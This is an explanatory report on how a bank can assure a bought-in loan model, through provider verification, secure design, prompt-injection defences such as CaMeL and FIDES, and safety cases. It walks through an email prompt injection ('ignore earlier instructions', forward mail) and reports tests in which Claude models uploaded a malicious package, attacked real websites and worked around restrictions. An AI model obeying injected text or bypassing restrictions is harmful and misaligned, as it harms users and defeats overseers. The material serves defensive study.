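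A rival supplier could take over some of the checking. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how a buyer can choose the better of two black-box models when finding the right answer to a case is expensive. In a simple version, the buyer picks random cases and asks both suppliers to report the right answers and what each model says. If the reports differ, the buyer checks one point of disagreement and then believes the supplier who told the truth about it. One expensive check is enough if at least one supplier is honest, but two suppliers who agreed on the same lies would defeat the method. The method also needs cases whose right answers someone can determine on request, such as plainly wrong approvals.

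### Tests a customer can run alone

Attestation and cryptographic proofs need the provider's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider, some meant to verify its work and others to hide the customer's data from it. Customers could not adopt any of them on their own. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

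The only defence of service integrity in the review that a customer can run alone is model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how similar the answers are as strings of text. The test compares three averages:

gap = (similarity among the service's answers) + (similarity among the copy's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups).

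If all three averages are 0.6, the gap is zero. If the average similarity between answers from different groups is only 0.5 and the other two averages are still 0.6, the gap is 0.2, and the customer calculates whether chance could explain it. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting various kinds of distortion.

Its inventors used it in mid-2024 to audit nine companies that offered Meta's openly published Llama models. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's released weights. Customers of those 11 services were not getting quite the model they had been told they were getting, though the cause could have been a set-up mistake or undisclosed rounding of the weights rather than cheating.

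The test needs a trusted copy, which customers of closed models do not have. They can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. The bank could send 300 applications in March, send them again in June and look for changed decisions. If the supplier had installed an update that altered 1 per cent of decisions without telling the bank, the bank would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. But a dishonest supplier could store March's answers and repeat them.

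### Why sensitive test queries give themselves away

A customer who has a copy of the model can try to save effort with queries made to lie close to the border between two answers, where even slight tampering is likely to change the result. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studadies five methods of making such queries for image classifiers. In its scenario, a company owns a model and pays another firm to run it, as the bank might if it bought the loan model's weights and hired a hosting firm. The firm tampers with the model but keeps the original to answer any query that looks like a test.

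Hoque and colleagues prove that sensitivity itself helps the firm recognise the tests. Suppose that tampering changes the answer to a share *a* of test queries and a smaller share *b* of ordinary ones. The firm can make its own tampered copy, run every query through both models and flag those on which they disagree. It then flags a share *a* of the tests and lets through a share 1 − *b* of the ordinary queries. The average of these two rates is

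(1 + *a* − *b*) / 2.

Guessing gives 0.5, so any extra sensitivity gives the firm an advantage. With *a* at 0.49 and *b* at 0.07, the average is 0.71.

Detectors that also checked for other oddities did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.989 when the firm knew which method the owner used. The table shows how many queries the owner would then need for a 95 per cent chance of seeing ten changed answers.

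| Kind of query | Answers changed by tampering, before the firm filters | Queries needed after the firm filters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 96,400 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | At least 708,000 |

Ordinary pictures worked best because the firm could not tell them from its customers' queries. The exception was when the firm had prepared for the wrong method. A detector trained on MiSentry's queries missed most of PublicCheck's, and the owner needed only 66 queries. The team also designed queries that blended in better, but tampering changed their answers hardly more often than it changed the answers to ordinary pictures.

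The experiments covered only image classifiers and certain kinds of tampering, but the proof does not depend on the type of model. A bank with its own copy of the loan model should therefore test the hosting firm with real applications that the firm has not seen before, mixed in with the day's other applications. Even this test would not reveal a signature-based backdoor that the firm had added.

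### The cryptography underneath

Signed files, committed training records, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on cryptography that nobody can break in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

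Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so nobody can tell from the statement whether any particular signature, attestation or proof is affected. The bank can still ask its supplier which algorithms each of these uses and when the supplier will move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Replacing a file's signature is fairly easy because the supplier can sign the same file again with a new method. Attestation may take longer to change because it depends on keys the chipmaker built into the processor.

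## Building security in from the start

Signatures, scans and tests apply to a model that has already been built. Security engineers also start earlier, by looking for flaws in the design and limiting the damage each part of a system can do. Software companies adopted this approach after years of "penetrate and patch", in which hackers found flaws in finished products and developers fixed them one at a time.

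In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the access its job requires. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate user instead of letting in an attacker. A third is complete mediation, under which the system checks every attempt at access, not only the first.

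A designer can apply these rules to a part without knowing how it works inside. The bank can keep its loan model away from the payments system whether the model consists of three rules or a billion weights.

### Reviewing the loan model's design

The Berryville Institute's 2020 analysis, by McGraw and colleagues, applies this way of thinking to machine learning. It lists 78 risks and suggests controls for many of them. The table applies one risk from each of the nine components of a system to the loan model.

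| Component | What could go wrong | A control |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The model's own decisions shape the records that train its successor | Look for such loops and break them |
| Dataset assembly | Somebody mixes monthly incomes with yearly ones | Check ranges and outliers |
| Datasets | The test loans are near-copies of the training loans | Measure how far the two sets overlap |
| Learning algorithm | An employee quietly changes a training setting | Lock the settings and record the reasons for them |
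| Evaluation | The supplier picks test loans that flatter the model | Publish the test data and results |
| Inputs | An applicant shapes the form to win approval | Compare it with independent sources, such as tax records |
| Model | A rival copies the model by querying it | Limit what each answer reveals |
| Inference (running the model) | An intruder gets into the server | Separate development machines from live ones |
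| Outputs | Somebody alters a decision on its way to the payments system | Sign each decision |

The control for outputs is an addition, because the analysis lists none for that component.

A review can find some flaws that an accuracy test would miss. Suppose the bank's loan model wrongly refuses most taxi drivers. The bank then collects few records of taxi drivers who repaid, the next model learns from those records, and a test on the same records can't expose the mistake. A reviewer who traces where the data comes from can spot this feedback loop before anyone trains a model. The bank could then plan to grant a few loans at random to applicants the model would refuse, and see who repays.

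A review also reveals conflicts between good aims. Loan officers would like the model to report a confidence score so that they can examine doubtful cases themselves. But if applicants see the score too, a dishonest broker can change one field at a time to see which changes raise it. If the bank reported only a refusal, the broker would learn nothing from most of those attempts. McGraw and colleagues advise against giving untrusted users low-confidence results, and accept that this seriously constrains normal engineering. The bank could show the score only to its officers, although it would still have to give refused applicants its reasons.

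Adam Shostack, a specialist in this kind of review, welcomed the analysis but found the list hard to use. On Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, he notes that risks overlap, so a reviewer may not know whether a leak belongs under "data confidentiality" or "storage". The overlap matters little if reviewers find the leak under either heading. He also notes that the list mixes attackers' actions with consequences, such as legal trouble. He considers the list more useful as a finished analysis than as a tool for producing new ones.

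In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw estimates that at least 60 per cent of a system's security risk comes from the data used to train, test and operate it. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that a bank with time for only one part of the review should check where the loan records came from and who could change them.

### What a supplier's process can show

The bank can't review the supplier's system this way without the supplier's cooperation, but it can ask whether the supplier has done so. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create, offers a way to describe the answer. Its researchers interview companies about their software security work and record which activities they carry out, such as reviewing designs, training programmers and testing for break-ins. The first edition, in 2009, covered nine companies, and later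 ones have covered more than a hundred. A company can use the results to see which activities are common among its peers and which it lacks.

BSIMM describes what companies do, but doesn't measure how secure their products are. Suppose one supplier's product starts with 20 serious flaws and its reviews remove 80 per cent of them, leaving four. Another supplier's simpler product starts with only three, and the supplier reviews nothing. The first supplier would look far better in a survey of activities, but its product would have more serious flaws.

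Evidence about process is most valuable where outside tests can't help, as with a signature-based backdoor. The bank can ask how many of the supplier's employees could change the training data or weights without anyone else's involvement, whether a second person had to approve each change, and who could edit the logs. Good answers make it less likely that a single dishonest employee planted a backdoor. They offer little assurance if the supplier itself is dishonest, because the people who would plant the backdoor also run the process.

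### An assistant that reads a malicious email

A buyer can also design a secure system around a finished model. This has become important for agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account, because a language model may follow instructions in anything it reads.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to summarise recent messages about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of those messages comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant's model receives the request and the messages as one long text, and it may obey the attacker. This attack is called prompt injection.

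Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for designers: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

The simplest design that follows the rule lets the model choose actions from a fixed menu and never shows it the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or open the password page. An email assistant needs more freedom. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

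CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, develops Willison's idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For the request above, the steps would be:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the messages about the project, have them summarised, send the summary to the manager.
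2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns a summary. The interpreter stores that too.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the data involved against a security policy, and then allows or blocks the action.

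The attacker's message can fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. The message also can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the message.

### Tracking where data may go

A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a discussion channel and send him a meeting time. An attacker posts a false address for Bob there. The assistant follows the user's plan exactly, but the message goes to the attacker.

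CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address would be labeled as coming from an untrusted channel, and a policy could forbid sending messages to such addresses.

Labels have to survive when the assistant combines data. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, give the rules for their own system, FIDES. If a summary draws on messages *x* and *y*, then

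readers(summary) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

where ∩ means the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one message, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Carla may read the summary. The policy allows the assistant to send it only if every recipient is on that list. Trust works in a similar way: the summary counts as trusted only if both messages do.

Some requests need a looser rule because the right plan depends on what the messages contain. For example, if a user asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if anyone has requested one, the planning model has to learn whether anyone did. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't use it to send the planning model a new instruction.

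The bank could use the same idea for the payslips that applicants upload. A separate copy of a language model would read each payslip and could return only a number, which ordinary software would compare with the income on the form. Instructions hidden in a payslip could then make the model return a false income for that applicant, which a forged payslip could do anyway. They couldn't make it open other applicants' files or approve a loan.

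The bank needs to control the tools and the interpreter, but black-box access to the models is enough.

### How much protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Their main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without any attack.

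| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

After the team removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. A defence in which the model first predicted which tools it would need, then lost access to the rest, reduced this to 20. With enforced policies, no attack succeeded against either agent.

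The ordinary agent lost so much because reading a single untrusted message blocked most of its later actions. FIDES avoids part of this loss by storing untrusted text outside the planning model's context. With FIDES's policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from reading the stored text.

FIDES completes more tasks with better models. With o1, a later model that reasons before it answers, it completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with the earlier model. It fails some other tasks by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies exist to prevent.

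Two other teams have rerun CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 runs and blocked every attack in the attacked runs that finished. With the checks off, it completed 32 or 34, depending on the model, and a few attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had some interest in the result, but both found that its security came with a low task completion rate.

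By the rule of three, 629 failed attacks with no successes would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.5 per cent, but an attacker who has studied CaMeL won't limit themselves to similar attacks. CaMeL's structure is a better reason for confidence. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, about two-thirds, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. If the user asked for a summary of recent payments, the plan has no step that sends money, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

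### What a fooled model can still get wrong

These designs limit what a model can do but don't make its judgement sound. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. A policy could have blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked the payment the original file called for.

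Lending has the same difficulty because the applicant's own documents are supposed to influence the decision. The bank therefore can't use a rule about untrusted data to block their influence. A backdoor in the loan model would produce bad approvals, so the bank would still need a cap on automatic loans.

The planning model might also contain a backdoor, so its plan could be malicious. Garby and colleagues prove that in their system even a completely compromised planner can't bypass the policies, as long as its plans don't use a special command that declares untrusted data acceptable. But the people who write the tools must label the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive action.

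### Gaps between the design and the program

A sound design can have holes once somebody programs it. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's tracking of data, one of which depends on something the program doesn't do. Suppose an account balance is secret, and a program contains these steps:

1. Set the value "rich" to yes. This value is public.
2. If the balance is below a million, change "rich" to no.
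3. If "rich" is yes, send an email.

When the balance is low, the program changes the value while handling a secret, so CaMeL labels the value secret. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, the value stays public, and the email goes out, which reveals that the customer is rich. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

CaMeL has another gap, outside the part that tracks data. When a plan fails, an outer loop prompts the model for a new one. Whether a plan fails can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one number among a million.

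Garby and colleagues closed these gaps in their own system by proving its security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proofs apply to the program that runs the agent, rather than to a separate design that the software might not follow. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check of every path a plan could take before the plan starts. CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen, so a missing approval can go unnoticed until near the end of a long job. If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks a rule, such as "pay out no loan before an officer approves it", the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

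Connecting several secure agents can also create a vulnerability. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to others. The coordinator may treat some text as untrusted but then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. In their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded when instructions and untrusted data passed between agents through separate channels. Even a 0.2 per cent success rate matters, because an attacker who understands the weakness can target it.

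The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because what they should do next depends on what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version that writes one plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. It kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of large commercial models. An attacker can still change what is on the screen to make the agent take a branch the attacker chose, because every branch is part of the legitimate plan.

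### Defences added to a finished agent

Many companies instead add protection to an agent that already mixes instructions with untrusted text. They train the model to ignore instructions in documents, filter its input for attacks, or ask the user to confirm important actions.

Training and filters stop many crude attacks and reduce a model's usefulness only slightly. But both depend on a model recognising an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack until the model misses it. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the twelve published defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

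User confirmation suits an email assistant fairly well, since people expect to check a message before it goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve things they shouldn't, and that even an alert user may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

A bank can use both a filter and CaMeL. Putting the filter in front of CaMeL would reduce the number of attacks that reach the quarantined model, where they could corrupt its summaries. But it would be a mistake to give an agent access to the payments system because its filter had a good score.

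### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers of language models can apply least privilege to knowledge by filtering out training data that a model doesn't need. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals of dangerous requests. It is harder to teach the model dangerous knowledge that it never learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, far longer than models protected only by later training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied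 in the prompt, so a model that can search the web needs other protection as well.

Removing training data had a smaller effect on hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its failure rate doubled, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent. A likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about particular viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology.

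Removal also works only for dangers that developers can identify in advance, so it can't eliminate a backdoor whose poisoned examples look like ordinary text.

### Whether early fixes beat late ones

The best evidence for preventing flaws comes from Android, Google's phone software. Most of its serious vulnerabilities used to be memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. C and C++ allow these errors, while Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them before the program can run. Google began writing more of its new code in Rust and similar languages and left most of the old code alone. In 2024 it reported that memory-safety errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent.

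The number of memory-safety errors fell along with their share, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common. Google was also improving its testing in those years, so the new languages may not explain the whole decline. Still, decades of finding and patching such errors in C and C++ had not produced a comparable decline.

Machine learning has no equivalent of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors, because no way of training a large network rules out backdoors. The closest parallels are narrower guarantees. A backdoor trigger would be visible in a short list of readable rules, and an agent without access to the payments system can't be tricked into making a payment.

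A more common argument for early fixes is that a flaw found late is many times more expensive to repair than one found early. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested this in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using records from a large set of software projects, and found that delayed fixes did not generally take more effort. However, they considered programmers' time, not what an attacker might do before the fix. The result may also not apply to trained models, where removing a flaw can mean repeating part of the training. Android's experience, where a whole class of errors became rare, is therefore better evidence for designing security in early than a rule about repair costs.

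Anthropic's tests in 2026 show what can happen when a restriction is stated but not enforced. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company was testing unreleased models' hacking abilities in an environment built by an outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

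Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and security tests and added protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

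On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

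Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have led to the same restriction before the tests began, at least for tests that didn't need the internet. A model can't work around a missing connection the way it can work around an instruction. But the company found its configuration errors by searching records of what its models had done, and a design review might well have missed them because the design on paper was correct. Late checks are still needed to find out whether the system was built as designed.

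### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers both early and late measures. ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025. It sets out 13 principles over five stages of a system's life:

| Stage | What ETSI asks for | An example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Trained staff, an assessment of threats, human responsibility | Decide who can overrule a decision |
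| Development | Protected data and models, checks on suppliers, documentation, testing | Record where each set of loan records came from |
| Deployment | Clear information for users | Tell loan officers which kinds of applicant the tests left out |
| Maintenance | Security updates and monitoring | Look for a sudden rise in one broker's approvals |
| End of life | Secure disposal of data and models | Erase old copies of the weights |

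The standard also tells developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. This would help the bank if the supplier changed the loan model between March and June, provided the supplier told the bank.

In 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI that adds to its general guidance on secure software development. The profile recommends that developers prepare their staff and tools, protect code and weights from tampering, build and test the model securely, and respond to vulnerabilities after release. Its additions for AI include checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it. The profile covers development but not how customers run the finished system, so the bank would need other guidance on limiting an agent's access to its accounts.

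Both documents mostly set goals and leave the method open. A supplier could follow the advice on poisoned data with a quick search for outliers or by spending months tracing where each record came from. The bank should therefore ask what the supplier did, what it found and what it changed, since a supplier that reports finding nothing may not have looked thoroughly.

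## Combining the evidence and having outsiders check it

By now the bank may hold test results, scan reports, signed files and the supplier's answers about its working methods. Each is partial evidence about the loan model, and the bank still has to work out whether together they justify using it. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

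### A case for the loan model

An assurance case starts with a top claim precise enough to be proved wrong. "The model is secure" is too vague. Suppose the bank lets the model decide personal loans of up to $20,000, and claims that wrong or fraudulent approvals will cost it no more than $2 million over the next year. The bank then breaks this claim into smaller ones and records the evidence and remaining doubts for each.

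| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely makes plainly wrong decisions on ordinary applicants | No failures on 3,000 past applications | Next year's applicants may differ |
| Applicants can't win approval by shaping the form | A red team's failed attacks; income checks against tax records | A new attacker may try something else |
| Nobody has planted hidden behaviour | Scans of the weights; records of who could change them; a proof that nobody with no income and debts above $50,000 gets a loan | Some backdoors pass every feasible scan, and the proof covers only those applicants |
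| The model making the decisions is the one the bank tested | A signed file; hardware attestation | Somebody may have stolen a signing key |
| The bank would catch a run of bad loans early | An officer reviews one approval in ten; staff have rehearsed the return to the old method | The officer may not recognise a bad loan |

The claim about hidden behaviour stays unsupported. The evidence for it makes a clumsy backdoor less likely but is almost no help in ruling out a well-made one, and more scanning won't change that. It is better for the bank to rearrange the argument so that the top claim no longer depends on this one than to use the supplier's assurance in place of the missing evidence.

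The officer's reviews make this possible. If the officer picks one approval in ten at random, the chance of missing all of *n* bad loans is 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 29. At $20,000 each, 29 loans would cost $580,000. So if a backdoor attack occurred, the bank could suspend the model and probably still keep its losses under $2 million. The argument now depends heavily on whether the officer can recognise a bad loan, which the bank can test by including invented ones among the approvals to be reviewed.

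### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can fit a claim and still be useless, because it fits the opposite claim equally well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, recommend measuring the difference. Let *c* be the claim and *e* the evidence. One measure they describe is

(P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)) / (P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)).

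Suppose *c* is the claim that the model has no backdoor of some common type, and *e* is a scan that raises no alarm. If the scanner passes every clean model and 12 per cent of backdoored ones, the result is 0.88/1.12, or about 0.79. For an accuracy test, which a backdoored model passes as easily as a clean one, the result is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually advise working out the numbers. Asking whether the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false is often enough to expose weak evidence.

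A recorded doubt is called a "defeater". Some defeaters undercut the evidence, as when the bank learns that its 3,000 test loans were also in the supplier's training data. Others contradict the claim itself, as when a red team wins approval with a forged payslip. Someone then has to show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the model, its surroundings or the assurance case.

Assurance 2.0 also favours deductive steps, in which the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. The loan case fails this test because nothing in the table rules out a software fault that pays out every loan twice. The bank would need a further claim that its list covers every way to lose the money. If it can't support that claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a "something missing here" marker in the argument so that nobody forgets the gap.

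Calculating the overall confidence in a safety case can give discouraging results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader had to be 99.3 per cent confident in each of the fragment's only seven components, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95, and few claims about a trained model deserve that much confidence.

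This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Backups have the opposite effect. If two independent safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. That favours the officer's reviews over one more scan. The percentages are unreliable, however. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a case, which found that all 12 could produce implausible results.

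### Adapting the method to machine learning

Engineers at the University of York have produced the most detailed recipe for a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that developers can measure.
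3. Collect data to match.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Put it into the wider system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a section of the argument, built from a standard pattern. After a failure at any stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

The second stage takes the most judgement. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each person be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The bank would likewise have to turn "don't lend to people who plainly can't repay" into a maximum error rate, and justify the rate it chose.

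*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this method to a component that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake automatically. The full method yields 34 pieces of evidence, many of which have to come from the developer, so a bank that buys a finished model can ask for an AMLAS case but can't write one. The method suits the loan model in one respect, because it concentrates on models that learn once from labelled examples. But it starts from hazards that system engineers have already identified, so the case will cover a fraudulent supplier only if someone has listed that as a hazard.

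Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, took up safety cases around 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can do the harm but can be trusted not to. An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable of the harm.

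Feakins and colleagues, who come from the same York tradition as AMLAS, think these cases use the name but leave out much of the method. Most are started after the model is finished, and the argument for safety is that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. In one frontier template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is backed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. One reason to want that argument, from Yu and colleagues, is that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

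### How a safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

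Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and later became a judge, described the Nimrod safety case as "paper safety" in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He says that officials signed the case off during a slide presentation when 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew that it existed.

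The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, and a long document full of diagrams can make a decision they have already made look like a conclusion drawn from the evidence. This could happen if a bank signed its contract in January and commissioned a case in March. Critics of AI safety cases make a similar point. Feakins and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

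Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended making them short, having the people who operate and maintain the aircraft write them instead of consultants, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to have a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong objection to succeed, much as an attacker needs only one weakness in the system. At the bank, the team might notice that the officer reviews loans on Fridays, so a ring could take 200 loans between Monday and Thursday. Barrett and colleagues also want some of the challengers to come from outside the company.

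The Nimrod already had an independent adviser, so independence alone would not have saved it. An outsider has to know enough to find the flaw, have permission to look for it, and lose nothing by reporting it. Haddon-Cave's advice to bring the work in-house is compatible with calls for outside audit, because the people who know the system should write the case and then have it challenged by people with no stake in the answer.

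### What the Common Criteria levels demand

Buyers of security products have had a formal system of outside checks for decades. Under the Common Criteria, a licensed laboratory evaluates a product and a national body certifies the result. The standard defines seven evaluation levels, and each requires more evidence about the design than the one before.

| Level | Name | Design evidence from the developer |
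|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | A basic description of the product's interfaces |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Also its security architecture and main subsystems |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | A fuller account of both |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A design that describes individual modules, and the source code, with a sample traced to the design |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a notation with fixed meanings; well-structured code |
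| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy; all the security code traced to the design |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they agree |

A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it does more. A firewall certified at level 4 against weak requirements may protect a bank less than one certified at level 2 against strong requirements.

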